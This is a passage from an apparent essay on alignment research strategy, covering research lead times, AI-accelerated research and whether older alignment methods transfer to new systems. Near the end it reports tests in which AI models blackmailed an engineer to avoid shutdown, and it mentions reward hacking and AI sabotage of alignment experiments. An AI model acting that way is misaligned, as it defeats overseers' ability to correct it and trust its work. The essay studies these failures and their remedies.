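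Alignment research may also have failed to build on itself for other reasons. One reader blamed the online community where much of it appears, which rewards people for inventing their own frameworks, while academic journals push them to build on earlier work. Another, drawing on experience in universities, guessed that the chance of two competent researchers making each other more productive on a new problem was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. At those odds, ten researchers, who form only 45 pairs, would probably include no such match. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about 5 to 25 matches. The guess is rough, but it shows why a tiny field's failure to build on its own work is weak evidence about a larger field.

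### Whether alignment needs new concepts first

People have disputed the need for early foundations since at least 2013, when Yudkowsky and colleagues debated strategy with several critics in a recorded conversation (MIRI, 2013). Yudkowsky did not expect that he could make an AI project's system safe by handing over a set of results thirty years later, because he thought the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the ground up. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why a component such as a vision system would need a safety-conscious design. Yudkowsky conceded that a well-understood statistical component could go into a safe system, but doubted that anyone could add safety to the overall architecture afterwards.

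If Steinhardt is right, alignment without foundations would take more resources but still be possible. The companies that built language models added alignment training afterwards without waiting for a theory of alignment, and even Hubinger is fairly satisfied with the result so far. One of Soares's readers pointed out that an imperfect craft of alignment might be enough for a time if it worked on existing systems and improved before more capable ones arrived, perhaps with the existing systems' help. If a craft can keep ahead, alignment may never depend on the 25-year pieces. But Hubinger worries about work that people can no longer check, which is a reason to doubt that a craft can keep ahead.

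Readers also objected that engineering work can be divided among many people, as it was in wartime and in the Apollo programme. Soares's defenders agree that many engineers could help once somebody has worked out what to build, but they think alignment has not reached that stage. Large programmes have failed when the ideas they needed did not yet exist. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort in the 1980s to build intelligent computers.

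The distinction between serial and parallel work only loosely matches the distinction between foundational and empirical work. Interpretability is empirical, but someone had to find a way to interpret modern language models before many people could apply it. Parallel work can also show which serial work is worth doing. If a few hundred experiments would show that a theoretical question rests on a mistake, a theorist who starts before seeing the results may spend 25 years on the wrong question.

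### Whether more people shorten the work

Economists have tried to measure how well research parallelises. Many use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research effort, *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes the effect of adding researchers at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0, extra researchers make no difference, as with the long pieces of research Soares describes.

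Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of this exponent and found an average of around 0.2. The time needed to reach a given level of technology is proportional to *I*^(−*λ*), so at 0.2 a tenfold increase in researchers would shorten a 25-year task to about 16 years. Shortening it to five years would take about 3,000 times as many people, so a field of 300 would have to grow to more than 900,000. This limit is much weaker than the toy model's, but it would still make a late rush very inefficient.

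The figure of 0.2 is uncertain, however. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and their average was higher among studies that measured research effort by labour. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why such estimates are hard to make. Someone studying progress in computer chess, for example, could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the two numbers may grow at very different rates. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is weak support for Soares, because it mostly reflects poor data. If an economist counts the wrong people, progress will seem not to depend on how many there are. These studies also concern the general advance of technology, and a search for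 one missing concept may respond to effort differently.

Citation data once seemed to support the idea that small groups produce the new concepts. Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used data on more than 50 million teams and found that small ones tended to introduce new ideas while large ones developed existing ideas. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2019 became very influential. It relied on a "disruption index", which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work that it built on:

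Disruption = (*N*F − *N*B) / (*N*F + *N*B + *N*R)

*N*F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*B is the number that cite both, and *N*R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If these are 30, 10 and 60, the score is 0.2. If the paper reported the same discovery with a longer reference list, some of the 30 would probably cite one of the added references, and many more papers would count towards *N*R. The numbers might become 20, 20 and 160, which would give a score of zero.

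Large teams cite more references, so the index penalises them. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar reference lists. The large teams then scored higher than the small ones. A new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time, gave the same result and was better at identifying recognised breakthroughs. Papers that won Nobel Prizes averaged 6.45 authors, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

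Successful scientists may attract more collaborators, so none of this shows that the extra authors sped up the discoveries. But the 2019 result is no longer evidence that new concepts come mainly from a few people working alone.

### How long foundational advances have taken

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses the study of causality as its example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others developed mathematics for inferring causes from observations alone in some cases, and engineers then wrote programs that do it in seconds. The conceptual stage was by far the slowest, but it may not have had to be. As a reader of the essay noted, the biologist Sewall Wright had already solved a simple version of the problem. The seventy years between his work in the 1920s and Pearl's may be due more to neglect than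 to a long chain of necessary steps.

Quantum mechanics fits Soares's account better. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born a year later, produced the first full version of the theory in 1925. But several physicists working at the same time then completed most of the theory within about three years. Albert Einstein, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, took eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915. The total is 61 years if the count begins in 1854, when Bernhard Riemann presented the geometry that the theory needed. Public-key cryptography had a practical system just a year after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. History can therefore be used to support almost any lead time, depending on the example and where the count begins.

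Lists of mathematical conjectures leave less room for choosing examples. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been resolved. The waiting times were consistent with a constant 1% chance of resolution each year, or an average wait of 100 years. In a similar analysis, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal fitted a half-life of 117 years, compared with 69 years for a constant 1% annual chance. These figures imply that between 14% and 22% of notable conjectures are resolved within 25 years, which would make Soares's 25 years optimistic.

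But conjectures often become notable because they resist proof. Hisano and Sornette suspected that the list omitted many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within years or a few decades. They also doubted that anyone could draw a meaningful conclusion from the data, because the number of mathematicians had changed so much. All of these waits also come from a time before AI could do much of the work. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 510 full resolutions among 717 open problems named in papers that made substantial use of AI.

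The pattern of the waits matters as well as their length. If a proof required ten steps in a fixed order, it would almost never come in the first few years, and its yearly chance would rise as mathematicians completed the steps. A constant yearly chance looks more like a search that could succeed at any time and that more searchers would shorten. This is only weak evidence, since Hisano and Sornette could fit other curves about equally well, and a mixture of easy and hard problems could hide the effect of steps that must be done in order.

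There is some evidence on the other side. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, found no significant change in how long proofs took for 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960. Using an index based on citation networks, they also estimated that scientific knowledge had grown by a steady amount each year while the number of papers grew exponentially. If so, a great many extra scientists did little to speed up progress. But the index is new and not widely accepted, and the result about conjectures has another possible explanation. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the rate of world population growth. The number of mathematicians per conjecture may not have risen, in which case the proof times are weak evidence of what happens when more people join the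 same problem.

Soares also quotes Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders survived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the subfield and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

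This partly supports Soares, because fields do change direction when a leader dies. But outsiders had apparently been deterred by the prospect of challenging the leaders, not by the leaders' use of their control over money or journals. If part of a generation's delay comes from deference, a field could shorten it by encouraging challengers. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They warn against applying their own results to fields with very different team structures, such as pure mathematics.

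The history shows that foundational advances can take decades, but it does not establish a minimum of 25 years or any other number. It is also poor evidence about what a large, well-funded group could do, because such groups have worked on few of these problems.

### When the argument works

Suppose, though, that Soares is right and the longest chain takes 25 years. Whether foundational work can finish then depends on when AGI arrives:

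| AGI arrives in | Foundational work begins now | Foundational work begins in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Fails | Fails |
| 26 years | Finishes with a year to spare | Fails |
| 40 years | Finishes | Finishes |

Starting immediately changes the outcome only in the middle row. If AGI is close, the premises that make a late start hopeless make an early start hopeless too, so the argument for an early start works only if AGI is far off or researchers have already completed part of the chain. For example, a 25-year chain that began when MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 would end in 2038.

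Soares seems to have accepted this. His median estimate for AGI was sooner than decades away, but he expected that if humanity succeeds, it will have had more time than that. He wanted many more people to work on foundations, but was too pessimistic about that work to want humanity to rely on it alone.

By the 2026 expert panel's figures, there is a roughly 40% chance that AGI will arrive before a 25-year chain of research started today could finish. If the AI Futures Project is right about AGI arriving in 2027, that research has almost no chance of finishing first.

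Because nobody knows the length of the chain or the date of AGI, delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by much less than it does in the toy model. Suppose the slack, meaning the number of years from the end of the chain to the arrival of AGI, is equally likely to be anything from minus 20 to plus 30. Starting now then gives a 60% chance of finishing in time, and each year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. Bringing AGI two years closer, which ruins the project in Soares's example, lowers it by four. Those are serious losses if the stakes are as high as Soares believes. But a theorist should wait a year if the benefits, such as a clearer view of the systems the theory must cover, would add more than two points.

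## Whether AI researchers can shorten foundational work

Adding people cannot shorten the 25-year pieces of work in Soares's model, but AI systems that think faster could. If they can do theoretical research at many times human speed, they might complete decades of it in a few years, and people would have much less reason to start now. But this possibility is also a new reason to do foundational work, because somebody has to tell the AI systems what to work on.

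### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that foundational work may be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it before transformative AI arrives. At some point people will be able to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but they can only hand over questions already developed far enough to describe. Even a very incomplete agenda could then serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

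Nesov applies this argument mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI can be used sooner, so the case for them depends less on this argument. The argument doesn't require believing that AI might arrive late, so it still applies if AI arrives early, when the lead-time argument fails.

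One reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such work by about a factor of ten. Time spent on theory also takes away from testing existing models and from policy work. The reader also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists who accept the argument can carry on as before. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, and much of it depends on how quickly AI could finish the research that people leave incomplete.

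### A worked example

Suppose a 25-year chain of research has not yet begun, and AI becomes available that does most of the work ten times as fast as people. Suppose also that 30% of the chain cannot go any faster. That part takes 7.5 years and the rest takes 1.75:

25 × (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 25 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 9.25 years

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. The same calculation with other numbers gives the following times, in years:

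| Share that cannot go faster | Rest runs 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 16.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

Once AI does most of the work ten times faster, further speedup matters less than reducing the share that can't be sped up. If 30% of a 25-year chain of work must happen at human speed, going from ten times to a hundred times faster on the rest saves about a year and a half. Staying at ten times but reducing the fixed share from 30% to 10% saves four and a half years. To finish in three years at ten times human speed, no more than about 2% of the chain could be fixed. Anyone who expects AI to do decades of theory in a few years is assuming that almost all of it can be sped up.

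### What might stay slow

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, examines what could hold back research even after AI can do all of it. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at once and then combine the results, since two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

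Trammell describes two such limits in AI research. Experiments have "serial depth", because some of the computations in training a model must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. AI researchers also have to coordinate, and copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Coordination should be easier in other ways, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share notes without years of training.

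For alignment theory, experiments seem the more likely source of a fixed 30%. A theory of how models acquire goals during training would need tests on trained models. If each test took two months and its result determined the next one, 45 tests would take 7.5 years, no matter how quickly the theorist thought between them. People may also cause delays if they insist on understanding each result before they let anyone build on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's broader point that even AI able to improve itself would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

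Some theoretical research includes little work that AI can't speed up. Soares's suspend button problem, for example, doesn't require training a model, so AI might speed up almost all of the work on it. Nobody has measured what share of the work in any alignment agenda can't be sped up, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied limits of this kind. One proposed experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and observe when the additional agents began to duplicate work.

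### How much AI speeds up research now

METR's evidence that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled comes from unusually close access to the company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

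The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it supports the conclusion.

Doubling the rate of progress falls far short of working ten times faster. But progress depends on more than researchers' labour, so AI may already be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

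Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so for that rate to have doubled or tripled, labour must have sped up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cotra describes the effect as researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, the kind of speed-up that would help with serial work.

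Other people get lower figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough to double overall progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses this equation:

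software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Making progress 2.5 times faster through labour alone would require labour to speed up about 5.3 times. If computing power for experiments rose by the same factor as labour, a 2.5-fold increase in each would be enough.

Pen-and-paper theory needs few experiments, so the labour speed-up is the more relevant figure. Using 2.5 instead of 10 in the worked example gives 14.5 years instead of 9.25. But both speed-up figures come from work on making models more capable, and most of METR's public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A company could get much faster at such work without getting much faster at inventing concepts.

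Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate calls for some caution because the company used its own models to rate the work. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The very rapid rise since February matters more than the August level for a plan that depends on what AI can do in a few years.

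### Choosing experiments and judging research

Theoretical research takes judgement about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement on eight open-ended AI research problems, including making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

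The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. This measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 14.6 months and showed no sign of accelerating.

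Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. They found no new components in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts did not invent any either. The problems could therefore be solved well without new concepts, so the result is only weak evidence about whether AI could produce them when needed.

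Unlike alignment theorists, the models could also see a score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two older models became roughly half as efficient. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores. But the drop is a reason to expect AI to do worse where nobody has agreed on a measure of success. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

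Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that choice in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. A coin flip would agree 50% of the time, and an expert human about 77%. The gap may close quickly, and experts can be wrong about which research is valuable, but for now AI seems much better at carrying out a research plan than at choosing one. This supports Nesov's claim that people should supply the agenda.

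According to Winsome Marketing's summary of an Anthropic report, Claude completed an open-ended safety project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without human instruction at each step. This is evidence about empirical alignment research, but theoretical computer science offers an example closer to foundational work.

### A proof in theoretical computer science

The 3-SAT problem is to determine, given a list of conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables, whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n* (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years to show that other problems were hard.

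In October 2026 an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves that the algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(*n*)) time, where o(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI had announced its own AI-produced refutation a day before Anthropic's paper appeared.

AI therefore took a step in pure theory that human researchers had not managed in 25 years, which makes it hard to argue that AI can only do engineering. This doesn't show that AI compressed 25 years of serial work, since many researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true and may not have tried hard to refute it. The hypothesis had also already been stated exactly, so everyone knew what would count as refuting it. Alignment theorists mostly lack such statements, and producing them is a large part of their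 work.

### Checking a proof and checking a definition

Anthropic wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can rely on such a proof without following it, and Anthropic says on the site that hosts the paper that people understand only "some parts" of the work. If AI produced theorems about alignment in the same form, nobody would need to trust the system that found them or spend years reading them.

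A person still has to check that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though for a slightly weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the version of the new algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound differs from trying every possibility only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem settles the theorists' question, but it doesn't help engineers solve real 3-SAT problems faster.

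This gap between a true theorem and what people wanted from it would be more dangerous in alignment. In the suspend-button problem, a computer could confirm that the correction θ makes the robot indifferent to the button, but it couldn't confirm that indifference is what the operators need. Indifference is not what they need, because the robot would also accept the deletion of the button's code. Someone found that flaw by thinking about how the robot might behave and what people would want it to do.

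AI may become good at finding such flaws too. It could search for cases in which a system satisfies a proposed definition and still does something terrible. People could judge many of these cases easily, so they could reject bad definitions much faster. The search would reduce the risk of accepting a bad definition, but people would still need to use their own judgement, because a definition that survived might be wrong in a way that neither they nor the AI had considered.

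### Trusting the researcher

Handing alignment research to AI requires the AI to be somewhat aligned already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments. One of Nesov's readers objected more strongly that the AI people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is especially uncertain whether anyone could solve alignment once AI systems fully design their own successors, because rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand.

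How much people need to trust an AI depends on the task. They need very little trust to accept a machine-checked proof of a statement they wrote themselves. They need more to accept an AI's report that an experiment worked, though they could ask someone else to repeat it. They need the most when an AI chooses the definitions and decides which objections matter, because a misleading choice could look reasonable and there may be no independent test. Nesov's proposal is most useful here, since a detailed agenda leaves fewer of the important choices to the AI. Present models may be safe enough to help with research on more capable ones, particularly if people check each step.

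### Capabilities research speeds up too

METR measured the acceleration of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. If alignment research accelerates by the same amount, it gains no advantage over capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of work at today's speed and AGI needs 26. If both go ten times faster, alignment takes 2.5 years and AGI takes 2.6, so alignment still finishes first, but by about five weeks instead of a year.

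Alignment research would finish after AGI arrives if a larger part of it could not be sped up. With 30% of alignment fixed and only 10% of capabilities fixed, alignment would take 9.25 years and AGI would take 4.94. Capabilities research could instead be the harder one to speed up, since it depends heavily on long training runs and some alignment theory does not. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capabilities progress from accelerating further over the next year. Nobody has produced a comparable measurement for alignment theory.

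The result also depends on how companies divide AI labour between kinds of work. Anthropic publishes its own figures on how it divides its computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the visit. Without independent figures, it would be rash to assume that alignment will get the share it needs as AI research speeds up.

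### What people should do now

The worked example also suggests that people should start with the parts of the theory that AI could not speed up. Suppose fast AI researchers will arrive in three years. If nobody does anything until then, the 25-year chain finishes 12.25 years from now. If theorists spend those three years on steps that AI could not speed up, they bring the finish forward by the full three years, compared with less than four months if they work on steps that AI could later do ten times faster.

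Long derivations of precisely stated results can therefore mostly wait, and so can projects that need a lot of engineering. People's time is better spent stating the problem. A useful handover would contain the conditions a solution must meet, examples that any proposed definition has to get right, and failed attempts with the reasons they failed, as Soares's account of the suspend button largely does. A future researcher, human or AI, could then reject a bad solution without repeating the years of thought it took to find the flaw.

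Theorists should also say in the handover what would show that the whole approach was mistaken. One of Nesov's critics worried that a flawed agenda would entrench bad ideas, and an AI that works through an agenda quickly and obediently could make this worse. Writing down the assumptions helps later researchers notice if any are false. If theorists cannot yet state a problem or a test of success, they have little to hand over, which is a reason to keep working on the problem themselves.

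Someone with enough computing power must also be willing to run the research. Nesov's readers disagreed about whether that would be a problem. Some expected companies to keep selling access to nearly their best models, so independent theorists could pursue their own questions. Others expected companies to keep the best models and most of the computing power for themselves, and thought nobody would pursue an agenda that the companies' leaders did not respect. METR's study included Anthropic models that the public could not use, so the second group's concern is already partly realistic. Theorists who want AI to finish their work therefore have a reason to explain that work to people at those companies before the systems are ready.

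## Whether work done now will apply to later systems

Alignment research helps only if it still applies when transformative AI arrives. One reason it might not is that researchers have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon than if it comes later, which *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes as nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt measures the loss by comparing work on a problem today with work on the same problem when AI has almost arrived. Five researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed how relevant present work would be if AI arrived within 20 years, compared with 20 to 70 years from now. Their answers ranged from half to three times as relevant, so they did not all agree that present work is less relevant if AI is further off.

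Poor transfer differs from nearsightedness, which means choosing a question that turns out not to matter. Research that transfers poorly may correctly answer a question that does matter, but for the wrong kind of system. In 1985, many AI programs were long lists of hand-written rules. A nearsighted safety researcher at the time might have designed a better lock for the room that held the computer, which would do little about programs that anyone can copy over the internet. Another researcher might have invented a way to predict what a program would do by checking all of its rules. Predicting a program's behaviour is still important, but this method would be useless for a neural network, which has no written rules to check.

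Waiting reduces the risks of nearsightedness and poor transfer, but someone who starts now can guard against the first by working on several problems and the second by testing a result on different kinds of systems. A theorist with no system to test has to rely on argument instead.

### Why each side expects its work to last

Advocates of theory argue that what experiments reveal about present systems may not hold once developers change the design. They say a theory of how any agent reasons or learns should last because it doesn't depend on a particular design. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, wants to resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction first, so that researchers can build interpretability tools that keep working on new systems. Researchers would then search an AI's internal concepts for one that describes a good goal, and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

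The usual reply is that a theory developed without a system to test it on may not describe any system that people build. To know what all very capable minds have in common, a theorist has to predict how minds change as they become more capable. A theorist who gets this wrong can spend years proving theorems that are correct but don't apply to any real system.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues defended OpenAI's choice to work on current systems on similar grounds. They thought experiments were essential for finding out which alignment methods work, and that experimenting forced them to keep up with the rest of machine learning. They also admitted that a disadvantage was not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

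Some alignment research is now about ten years old, and AI systems have changed enormously since it was done, so it is possible to check which of that research still applies.

### Training from human feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach AI systems tasks that people can recognise when they see them but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. They used an early version of the method that companies later applied to chatbots, but people compared video clips of an AI system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, instead of written answers. The model that learns people's preferences, called a reward model, gave clips scores that predicted their choices:

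P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. People kept comparing new clips while the AI system trained.

With 700 comparisons for each task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robot tasks, although the system never saw the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method did better than ordinary training on one driving game but never learned to pass the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a good one, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

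The experiments also showed how the method could go wrong. In one variant, a computer made the comparisons from the game's true score and supplied them all at the start of training. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made rallies extremely long. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations, and their system reached superhuman scores on two of nine games. They also reported reward hacking, in which a system finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people don't want.

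*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then applied the method to language models, which have little in common with a simulated robot. It used up to 60,000 human judgements for tasks that included writing summaries. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset. Although these models were trained on Reddit posts, they also summarised news articles almost as well as people had.

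Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those from the original, which had 175 billion. The main training run with human feedback used less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. The model also got better at following instructions in other languages, although very little of the feedback involved them.

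Within five years, researchers carried the method of learning a reward from comparisons and then training against it from robots and games to language. They had to replace the learning algorithm and add other kinds of training, but they kept the central idea. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that experimental results stop applying when the systems that produced them are replaced. But the method is famous because it lasted, so we can't infer from it what share of the experiments from 2017 would have transferred as well.

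By 2026, human preferences are one of several sources of reward for training models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and rewards that another model assigns using a written list of criteria. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, recommends checking answers with a program wherever possible, because a model can exploit flaws in a learned reward. It recommends human preferences mainly for open-ended helpfulness, which no program can check.

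Training also relies less directly on human judgement. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers can have AI models compare answers instead of people, though many systems still use some human supervision. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, still has a stage called "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but an existing reward model provides all the scores, with no new human judgements.

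### Chatbots that became agents

A method can also fail to transfer when a system's design hardly changes but people start using it for something else. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas while working independently with software tools. In these scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and concluded that the training had a gap. Most of the data for teaching the models to be helpful and harmless was standard human-feedback data from chats, with no examples of tool use. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but not when the models acted on their own.

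To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the results of three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so it could not have read about them.

| Additional training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
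| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 15% |
| The same situations, with better explanations of the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of such explanations | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the large set of explanations, although it was 28 times smaller and contained no situations in which the AI itself had to act. Examples of the right behaviour transferred less well than examples of the reasoning behind it, even when the behaviour was in situations very close to the test.

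Kutasov and colleagues also tried picking out good examples with the reward model that scored answers in Anthropic's human-feedback training, but the results were even worse than the 15%. They think the model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in these situations. This reward model did not transfer from chat to independent work, even though human feedback as a general method had transferred from games to chat.

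The comparison between model generations is encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two 4.6 models, none of which received that training. Kutasov and colleagues credit methods like those in their experiments for part of the improvement, but Anthropic had also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. In separate experiments, the gains from better data lasted through the later stages of a single model's training, which is some evidence that they are robust.

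A good test score, such as Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on the blackmail test, is much weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere once developers have trained it on situations like those in the test.

### A theorem about reasoning

Logical induction, one of the best-known results of MIRI's theoretical programme, concerns a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, because both follow logically from the rules of arithmetic. Real reasoners, including computers, have limited time, so they need reasonable beliefs about facts they haven't worked out yet.

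*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a 50% probability. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no simple program that can work out its trades reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited loss.

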